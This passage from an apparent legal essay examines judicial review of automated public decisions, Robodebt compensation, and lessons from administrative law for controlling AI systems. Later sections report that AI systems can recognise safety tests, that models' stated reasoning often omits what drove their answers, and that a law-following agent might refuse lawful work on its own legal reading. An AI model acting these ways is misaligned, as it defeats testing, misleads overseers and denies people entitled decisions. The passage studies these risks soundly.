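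American courts reach a similar result through remand without vacatur, in which they send a rule back to the agency but leave it in force. They apply a test that a federal appeals court set out in 1993, weighing how serious the agency's error is against the disruption that vacating the rule would cause.

### Universal injunctions after *Trump v. CASA*

Until 2025, American federal judges often issued universal injunctions, which barred the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given the federal courts. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Justice Barrett wrote that an injunction may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not go further to protect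 others.

Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could keep applying an unlawful policy to everyone who had not sued. This problem is especially serious for automated decisions, because an agency could exempt ten plaintiffs from a faulty program by adding their names to a list, then run it on a million others.

Claimants who want to stop the whole program therefore need another remedy, such as vacatur under the Administrative Procedure Act. If a court sets aside the rule on which a program depends, the rule no longer applies to anyone. *CASA* expressly left this remedy unchanged, although the government argues that vacatur too should protect only the parties. Vacatur also requires a final agency action, and a memo telling staff to start using a chatbot may not be one.

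The other route is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same legal problem. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally recognised a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. A class must share a common legal question, though Justice Alito had warned that judges might define classes loosely and so, in effect, bring back universal injunctions. People affected by a program that makes the same mistake in every case share such a question, but a common claim would be harder to show against a language model that treated similar cases differently.

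### Repayment and damages

An English court does not award damages merely because a public body acted ultra vires. Carla would also have to prove a wrong such as negligence, a breach of her human rights, or misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance requires that an official acted in bad faith, for instance by knowing that an act was unlawful and would probably harm someone, or by being recklessly indifferent to both. Without this limit on damages, officials might refuse to make difficult decisions, but the limit also leaves many people who were harmed without compensation.

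Money that the government took is easier to recover. In 1992 the House of Lords held in *Woolwich* that someone who pays a tax the state had no power to demand is entitled to get it back. The Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, does not let American courts award money damages, though state law can. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed people falsely accused by the unemployment agency's software to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million.

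### Ten years of Robodebt compensation

Robodebt's victims recovered what they had paid well before they received anything for the harm.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The scheme begins |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone, and a class action begins |
| Late 2020 | Most people receive their refunds |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement |
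| September 2022 | The government pays that settlement |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay another $475 million in compensation |
| June 2026 | The court approves the new settlement |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected period for fixed payments |
| From mid-2028 | Expected payments to people who asked for an individual assessment |

By the time of the first settlement, the government had refunded $707.9 million, so the dispute was largely about interest. The Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge thought that people who had paid invalid debts had a good claim to recover the money, but that their negligence claim was weak, because the judge doubted that the government owed them a duty of care. There was also little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was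 unlawful.

Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that each eligible person received simple interest for every day without the money, plus a share of the remaining settlement funds. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class received nothing. Most of them had sent in payslips in response to a Robodebt letter, and officials had calculated their debts from those payslips.

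The royal commission then published evidence about what officials had known, and in 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to reopen the settlement. The government settled again without admitting liability. The judge, Beach (2026), approved the deal in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the operative orders of 2021, and let the claimants add a claim for misfeasance. He wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it "certainly became clear by 2017".

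Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people could take a fixed payment or have their losses assessed individually. The lawyers expected the fixed payment to be between $750 and $1,750 for most people who had repaid an invalid debt. Individually assessed compensation was limited to $20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from financial loss, and to $50,000 for personal injury. Close relatives and partners of people whose deaths a Robodebt had contributed to could claim for the first time, if they had developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

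The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people registered, and put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. If all of them qualify, the average payment will be around $3,500. The company that financed the second case sought $71.25 million of the compensation. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that Beach allowed $35 million and the company appealed.

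Even then, parliament had to pass another law to stop the state from taking back some of the money, because compensation can normally reduce a person's benefits or go towards repaying the government. The Department of Social Services promised exemptions in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, records that the bill passed in September.

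Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the dates for the remaining payments. Someone who repaid a false debt at the end of 2016 will have waited about four years for a refund. If they asked for an individual assessment, they will wait more than eleven years for compensation. The government had abandoned averaging before it paid anyone, so these payments did not stop the scheme.

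### Getting a case to court

A court can intervene only if someone brings a case. In England, the claimant needs a sufficient interest in the matter, a test that courts interpret broadly enough to include many campaign groups. American claimants must show that the government's action has injured them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. They had almost no way to show this because the surveillance was secret.

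Cost is another obstacle. In England the loser usually pays the winner's legal fees as well as their own. The lawyers in the first Robodebt case agreed to charge nothing if they lost and to pay any government costs the court awarded. Their reasonable costs came to $8.4 million, and the judge thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case on other terms.

The claimant then has to prove what the system did. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's software and could dismiss those who scored badly, but the company kept the calculations secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go ahead because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The secrecy helped the teachers because they were challenging an unfair process. If they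 had needed to prove that the software used a factor the law did not allow, they would have lost because they could not see the calculations.

Sales thinks English judicial review fits these cases badly because it developed to examine one official's decision in one person's case, mostly on written evidence. He proposes several changes that judges could make without waiting for Parliament:

- **Earlier disclosure:** The duty of candour should apply before a claim begins. A claimant needs to know how the system works in order to persuade a judge that there is an arguable case.
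- **The burden of explanation:** If there are signs of a fault across the system, the public body should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because it holds that information.
- **Expert evidence:** Judges should be readier to hear experts, and may have to allow cross-examination. They can protect commercial secrets by limiting who sees the code.
- **Pilot cases:** Courts should bring together claims that involve the same algorithm and decide a few of them first.
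- **Time limits:** A claimant must normally act promptly, and within three months at the latest. Judges should be more willing to extend this when the system is opaque.

Shifting the burden of explanation to the public body would probably help claimants most. If a public body could lose a case for failing to explain its system, an opaque system would no longer protect it from challenge, and it would have a reason to buy a system it could explain.

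Sales is more cautious about letting courts condemn a whole system for creating too great a risk of unfair decisions. The Supreme Court rejected that approach to government policies in 2021, partly because judges are poorly equipped to assess statistics. In an earlier lecture, Sales suggested referring such questions to a commission of technical experts. Without such a body, English courts will struggle with a language model that errs in one case out of 200. Each victim can challenge a single decision, but that decision may reveal little about the other 199.

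Australia may soon make review harder to obtain. The Administrative Review Tribunal reconsiders federal decisions, and the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 would let its registrars dismiss cases they think have no reasonable prospects of success. The Law Council of Australia wants to leave that power to tribunal members (Taylor, 2026, *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill*).

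In migration cases, the tribunal could also give its decision orally and provide written reasons only on request. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre's *Submission to Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2026) warns that people could run out of time to seek judicial review. They would have 14 days to ask for written reasons, and the tribunal would have at least 14 more to supply them. Someone who asked on the last day might receive the reasons on day 28, leaving a week before the 35-day limit. The bill responds to a real backlog, but reasons matter even more when software has shaped the original decision. The lower house was still debating the bill on 18 August, when opposition member Wallace (2026) spoke on the *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*.

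### Ouster clauses and retrospective laws

A legislature can try to keep the courts out with an ouster clause, which forbids them to question a body's decisions. The clause meant to protect the Foreign Compensation Commission failed in *Anisminic*, so later drafters used stronger words. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about Britain's intelligence agencies, and Parliament provided that no court could question its decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction".

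In *Privacy International* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held by four votes to three that even these words did not prevent judicial review of an error of law. The majority thought Parliament would need still clearer language to let a tribunal determine the limits of its own power. The dissenters found the language clear enough, as Sales had in the Court of Appeal. The dissenters' reading is more natural, but the majority had a strong reason to resist it, because a body that nobody can correct effectively decides its own mandate.

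Courts do enforce some ouster clauses. In 2022 Parliament excluded most reviews of one type of tribunal decision, with exceptions for bad faith and serious unfairness, and the High Court applied the exclusion the following year. Australia's constitution guarantees the Australian High Court's power to review federal officials for jurisdictional error, so an ordinary statute cannot remove it.

A legislature can also retroactively validate actions that a court has held to be ultra vires. In 2013 the Court of Appeal held that Britain's regulations on compulsory work schemes for the unemployed were ultra vires. The government faced repaying about £130 million in benefits it had withheld from people who did not take part. Within weeks, Parliament passed an act validating the penalties. The courts later held that the act violated the right to a fair trial of people who had already begun their own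 challenges, but in Britain such a ruling does not strike down an act.

In 2025, Australia passed a law validating benefit calculations made between 2003 and 2020. Payslips in that period often covered parts of two benefit fortnights, and officials divided the pay between the fortnights by a method the statute did not permit. This method, called income apportionment, was much less crude than Robodebt because it started from real payslips, and its errors could favour either the recipient or the government. The 2025 law treats the method as having been lawful and lets people with affected debts apply for a payment of up to $600.

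There was a practical case for this, since many of the old payslips no longer exist and recalculating every debt would take years. But that case gets stronger with every unlawful decision an automated system makes, so an agency that makes a huge number of them is more likely to have them validated than one that makes only a few. A law that validates past decisions should at least leave existing court claims alone and compensate people who lost money, without making them prove their loss from records the agency threw away.

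### Does judicial review change how public bodies behave?

Sales hopes that court rulings will guide administrators before they act as well as correct them afterwards. If they do, even the few cases that courts hear in full could improve many decisions. In the early 2020s, the High Court in England and Wales received roughly 2,500 claims for judicial review a year, and fewer than one in ten reached a full hearing.

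These figures understate the effect of litigation because many public bodies concede before a court rules. Varda Bondy and Maurice Sunkin found in *The Dynamics of Judicial Review Litigation* (2009) that about 60% of the disputes they studied ended after the claimant's lawyer sent a formal letter, before a claim had begun. The Home Office also conceded early over its "streaming tool", software that graded visa applicants by risk and took account of nationality. It dropped the tool in August 2020, after campaigners had sued but before a court had ruled.

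Winning a case often changes the result for the person who brought it. Robin Creyke and John McMillan asked Australian federal agencies what had happened after courts sent decisions back to them between 1984 and 1994. The claimant eventually got a favourable decision in about 60% of the cases. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) found that American claimants obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts returned to agencies. The figures are not directly comparable, and the Australian one relies on the agencies' own reports, but both are too high for a fresh decision to be a formality.

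The effect on everyone else is harder to measure. Lucinda Platt, Sunkin and Kerman Calvo compared legal challenges to local authorities in England and Wales with official scores for the quality of the authorities' services in the early 2000s. Authorities that faced more challenges tended to improve afterwards. The challenges may have caused this, or the same problems may have attracted both lawyers and government inspectors.

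For *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law* (2004), Simon Halliday observed and interviewed staff in three English housing authorities whose decisions on homelessness had been challenged in court many times. He found that unlawful decisions were still common. Some officials did not know what the courts had held, some distrusted the applicants, and many had more cases than they could consider properly.

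Software removes some of these causes, such as officials forgetting a judgment or losing patience with an applicant. One correction to the code can apply a ruling to every later case, but somebody has to make it. Nobody did when the law behind Australia's compliance system changed. A court that finds a fault in a program could therefore order the public body to report back by a fixed date with the corrected rule and the results of rerunning the claimant's case.

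## Where does the comparison between agencies and AI systems hold?

A judge who orders a public body to correct its program will rarely be able to check the new code. Judges and legislators have faced a similar problem with expert agencies for more than a century. The staff of a drug regulator, for example, know far more about drugs than judges and legislators do. Courts and legislatures have still found ways to hold agencies to their mandates. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argued that these methods offer lessons for controlling AI systems.

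### Five lessons from administrative law

An agency that knows more than its overseers may drift from its purpose without their noticing, for example when the industry it regulates gains influence over it. Caputo sees the same knowledge gap and risk of drift in advanced AI, since people may be unable to understand a system's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests.

| Lesson | In administrative law | For AI systems |
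|---|---|---|
| Balance capability against control | Too much interference wastes an agency's expertise, and too little lets it choose its own aims | Supervisors face the same trade-off but have fewer tools for managing it |
| Delegate for limited purposes | Congress must supply an intelligible principle and authorise major policies clearly | People may need to keep some decisions, such as military uses of autonomous AI |
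| Use procedure where overseers cannot judge the substance | Courts check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons | Systems should give reasons and follow set steps |
| Involve the public | Agencies publish proposed rules and respond to comments | Systems should have to take comments into account and address them |
| Accept expertise | Congress could not do the agencies' work and remain a representative legislature | People should sometimes rely on a system that is better at a task |

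Caputo writes mainly about using AI to govern AI. In one example, an AI system proposes the capability threshold at which developers must test a new model thoroughly, and an accountable person decides whether to adopt it. The lessons are general enough to apply to a benefits system too, although Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit in many areas.

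Limited purposes carry over most easily, because a written mandate already limits an AI system to stated purposes. Public participation is harder to carry over. An agency that proposes a bad deadline may learn from a comment that it forgot about people in hospital, and can rewrite the rule. A program that applies fixed criteria cannot revise them in response to a comment, so somebody at the agency still has to read it.

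The comparison cannot show whether a delegation is lawful, and its lessons about supervising a system matter only once somebody has the authority to use it. Using a system can also widen the gap in knowledge, because the agency may know less about the model than its supplier does.

### The capability-accountability trap

In August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. Investigators found that the railway company had broken no law. Judges and legislators also struggled to work out what a fair freight rate would be, so in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose experts could work it out. But judges could not easily tell whether the experts had set the right rate.

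*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Government has to become more sophisticated to deal with a new technology, and the people who oversee government then understand it less. Courts responded by checking the commission's procedure, such as whether it had held a hearing and had enough evidence on record. The same thing happened with the agencies of the 1930s, and again when regulators began to rely on computers and complex science. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

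Each round added more procedure, until the procedure became hard to follow. A recent revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles changed one number. It took three years and drew 700,000 comments, and the agency wrote a 200-page preamble for it.

Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to make government easier to understand by giving power to people the public can identify. *Loper Bright* returned the interpretation of statutes to judges. In June 2026, the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. Caputo agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to follow, but thinks its solution sacrifices expertise.

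AI might offer a solution if it helps overseers as much as it helps agencies. For example, a congressional aide could ask a system which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and get an answer in minutes. In return for using AI, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, data, tests and changes. It would give notice when an update significantly changed the results or the factors behind them. If independent auditors had verified the system, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable, though claimants could still point to specific flaws.

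The scheme works only if the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of what government does. Caputo accepts that if both grow at the same rate, the dossier will just add paperwork. No agency has tried the whole scheme yet, so there is no evidence either way.

The Australian cases expose two gaps in the proposal. Caputo's list of contents for the dossier omits the statute that authorises the system, and Robodebt's arithmetic could have passed an accuracy audit. A rule about model updates would also have missed the unlawful benefit cancellations, because the law changed while the software stayed the same. Both gaps are easy to fix by naming the statute in the dossier and requiring a new check whenever the statute is amended.

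Caputo expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions that apply fixed criteria, and least with choices between competing values. Caputo is probably right about the technology's strengths, but Robodebt was a high-volume scheme of this type, so an agency should not assume a task is legally safe to automate just because it looks routine.

### What officials have to lose

An official who breaks the law can go to prison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the fear of personal liability as one of the strongest restraints on government, even though immunity rules and employers who pay the damages weaken the threat of civil claims. That fear does not restrain an AI system, which has no liberty, salary or career to lose.

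A legislature can still punish the people around the system, such as the minister who approved it or the supplier who misdescribed it. Proving their guilt may be harder, though, because misfeasance in public office requires bad faith, and if software selected the unlawful step, perhaps nobody knew about it until afterwards.

Legislators can also cut an agency's budget, which gives its managers a reason to change the agency's conduct. Cutting an AI system's budget only reduces the number of cases it handles. A contract that withholds payment for unlawful decisions would work better, because it gives the supplier a reason to prevent them.

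Professional norms are harder to replace. The government lawyers who warned against averaging incomes in 2014 belonged to a profession with duties of its own. A developer can train a model to produce similar warnings, but also decides what triggers them and can change this in the next version.

Officials also differ from one another. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. If 100 officials each had an independent 3% chance of reporting an unlawful order, there would be only about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) that nobody reported it. If 100 copies of one model all responded alike, and that model had a 3% chance of reporting the order, the chance that nobody reported it would be 97%. Real officials influence each other, so the 5% is too optimistic, and Robodebt ran for more than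 four years even though many people worked on it. Still, a varied staff provides some protection without anyone having designed it, and replacing that staff with copies of one model removes that protection.

### What a tester can do with a system

Unlike an agency, an AI system can be copied for testing. A tester can run 10,000 invented claims through the copy overnight, without affecting any real claimant, then change one setting and run the same claims again before deleting the copy. The system can also log every step, whereas an agency's files contain only what officials chose to write down.

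Corrections also spread further with AI systems. Caputo notes that when one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, overturning a decision on appeal does little to change that person's later decisions. A correction to a shared system reaches every later case, as does any mistake it introduces, so the agency should rerun the old tests before installing the correction.

Tests can mislead if the system behaves differently during them, just as an inspection can mislead if an agency tidies its files beforehand. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can recognise when somebody is testing their safety. The invented claims used in tests should therefore look like real ones, with badly scanned payslips and missing pages, and the tester should compare the results with logs of live cases.

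A legislature usually has to pass a statute to abolish an agency, while an administrator can switch off an AI system in a minute if the agency has kept enough staff to manage without it.

### Do models give their real reasons?

Under a rule from the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and ignore better ones its lawyers think of later. Caputo describes this as a duty to give the true reasons. Judges rarely ask what officials were privately thinking, but they can reject a reason that is plainly false. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the explanation was contrived.

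Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Caputo suggested that monitoring this reasoning, together with research into models' internal workings, might eventually give people a better guarantee than they get from human agencies. That depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method meant to make reasoning faithful, and describes how a model can give reasons that played no part in its answer or leave out factors that did.

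Researchers often test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its stated reasoning has left out what changed its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently did this in studies from 2023 and 2025. It also describes research from 2026 in which models often kept writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains another test, in which researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning.

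Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that found three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. But that comparison used a single set of questions and only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

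A model probably needs written steps to calculate a complicated benefit, but it can react to a hospital letter without them. Its stated reasons may therefore be least reliable for discretionary public decisions, where the real reasons matter most in law.

The actual reasons for a decision matter much less when the law leaves no choice. Ana qualified for help with her rent because she earned less than the limit, and anyone can check this without knowing what happened inside the model. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring systems to give legally valid justifications, which would be enough for a claim like Ana's. It would not be enough for Carla, who claimed late because she was in hospital. A decision-maker who rejects her excuse because of her nationality acts unlawfully, even if the length of the delay would have justified the same result.

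Human officials cannot reliably explain their own reasoning either. Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their judgments. A court cannot ask an official to decide the same case again with no memory of it, but testers can do this with a model. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which testers change the factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

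Suppose the council lets a model advise officials on late claims. Testers run the file of Carla, who is Portuguese, 100 times, and the model recommends rejecting her excuse 70 times. When they change only her nationality, to British, it recommends rejection 40 times. Nationality affects the advice, even if none of the explanations mentions it, and the council should stop using the model for this task. But about 40 of the 70 rejections might have happened anyway, so Carla could not prove from the test alone that her nationality decided her case.

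The reasons an official reads may also differ from the reasoning the model wrote first, so an agency should keep both texts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference.

Of the five lessons, using procedure in place of substance needs the most adaptation. Having to give reasons disciplines officials partly because it takes effort. An official who has to write a page explaining why a hospital stay was no excuse may realize while writing that it was a valid one. A model can produce a fluent page for either result with almost no effort, so the page is weaker evidence that anyone weighed the case. By 2026 Caputo was warning that courts would invite invented explanations if they simply asked agencies to explain AI output, which is why the dossier relies more on tests and audits.

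### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the President. Civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in government to work under a similar limit. A "law-following" agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its principal into trouble.

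Older proposals had programmers translate a few laws into code, as the council does with its gate. A law-following agent would instead apply the law as written in ordinary language, so it might catch an illegal action that nobody had foreseen. O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents. It now places them only on the people and organisations that use the agents.

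Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" for a wider programme, in which developers would design systems to comply with the law and to interpret vague instructions using lawyers' methods. Developers would also borrow legal structures, such as the rules that require a human agent to stay within a limited authority and sometimes to ask the principal what an instruction means. Kolt and colleagues see this as a minimum, because a system can do a great deal of harm lawfully.

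The case for refusal is strongest in government, where suing or prosecuting people afterwards is a weak remedy. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters officials.

But an agent that refuses unlawful orders has to decide what the law means, and may decide against the public body it works for. Suppose the council's lawyers choose the reading of "previous calendar month" that entitles Dev to help with his rent, but the model applies the other reading and refuses to approve his claim. Dev goes without the money, although no court has rejected the council's reading. A private company trained the model, and no legislature authorised that company to interpret the housing act. If 50 councils use the same model, its reading takes effect in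 all of them.

The workshop report raises the same difficulty about whether such a system should follow a statute's words or its purpose. Judges disagree about this, so a developer who chooses one approach is taking sides. Kolt and colleagues warn that letting systems choose which laws to follow could in time erode the rule of law, but they also think a system should not help carry out laws that support genocide or slavery.

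One answer is that declining to act is different from deciding. If the agent refuses, an official can still approve Dev's claim personally and take responsibility for it. The refusal settles the outcome only when no official is available. An agent should therefore refuse outright only when an order is plainly illegal, such as one that contradicts a court judgment, and should send doubtful cases to a person. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly expect agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases. This rule gives up some protection against unlawful orders that are cleverly disguised, but it leaves disputed interpretation to people whom a court can correct.

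Even a model that understands the law very well may not have the facts it needs. Nothing in Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT showed that DOGE would use the answers to cancel grants it had no power over, so a law-following chatbot might also have answered. An agent that DOGE told to send the cancellation notices would have had more reason to ask who had authorised them.

Agents also don't refuse reliably, as the door-lock tests by Zhan and colleagues showed, so a public body that uses a law-following agent still needs its external checks. The body should also count how often the agent refuses lawful work.

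### Does automation weaken the case for agencies?

The lesson about accepting expertise assumes that the agency has expertise. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that legislatures give agencies enormous power because agencies respond expertly and quickly to changing conditions. An agency that hands its decisions to software gives up those qualities and loses much of the justification for its power. In a 2019 essay with the same title, Citron and Calo gave examples of American systems that had ended cancer patients' public health insurance and removed voters from the electoral rolls.

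Robodebt fits this criticism well because it replaced officials who knew how to investigate income mismatches with a calculation that divided income by 26. The humanities grants also fit it, because Fox let ChatGPT's answers override the staff's ratings.

Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt tools that strengthen the reasons for trusting agencies. An agency could do this by moving its experts from deciding individual cases to designing and checking the system. It would have to keep enough people who can decide a case themselves, or nobody would notice when the system got one wrong.

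Coglianese is more optimistic in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argues that algorithms promise more accurate decisions and might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do because of their mathematical properties. He worries more that an automated state will lack empathy, though he does not think human bureaucracies have much of it. His point about faithfulness holds only if someone has given the algorithm the statute's objective, which nobody did in Robodebt.

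Others think that legitimacy does not come from expertise or accuracy. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much earlier work confuses legitimacy with such qualities or with public acceptance. They instead use theories of the state based on consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees that good performance does not make power legitimate, but defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. This definition is close to the public acceptance that Stone and Mittelstadt reject as a test.

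Abiri's practical proposals do not depend on who is right about the definition. Where nobody can fully explain each decision, a public body could publish stable principles stating what its system tries to do and what it will not do. It could also send a short, plain letter giving its reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and let people ask for a review.

Democratic authorisation matters most for the legal question. An agency's power comes from its statute and lasts even if its experts leave, so Calo and Citron's argument does not make an automated decision ultra vires. It does give legislators a reason to grant less discretion to an agency that plans to automate. Coglianese's argument is also limited, because greater accuracy does not give an agency a power it lacks.
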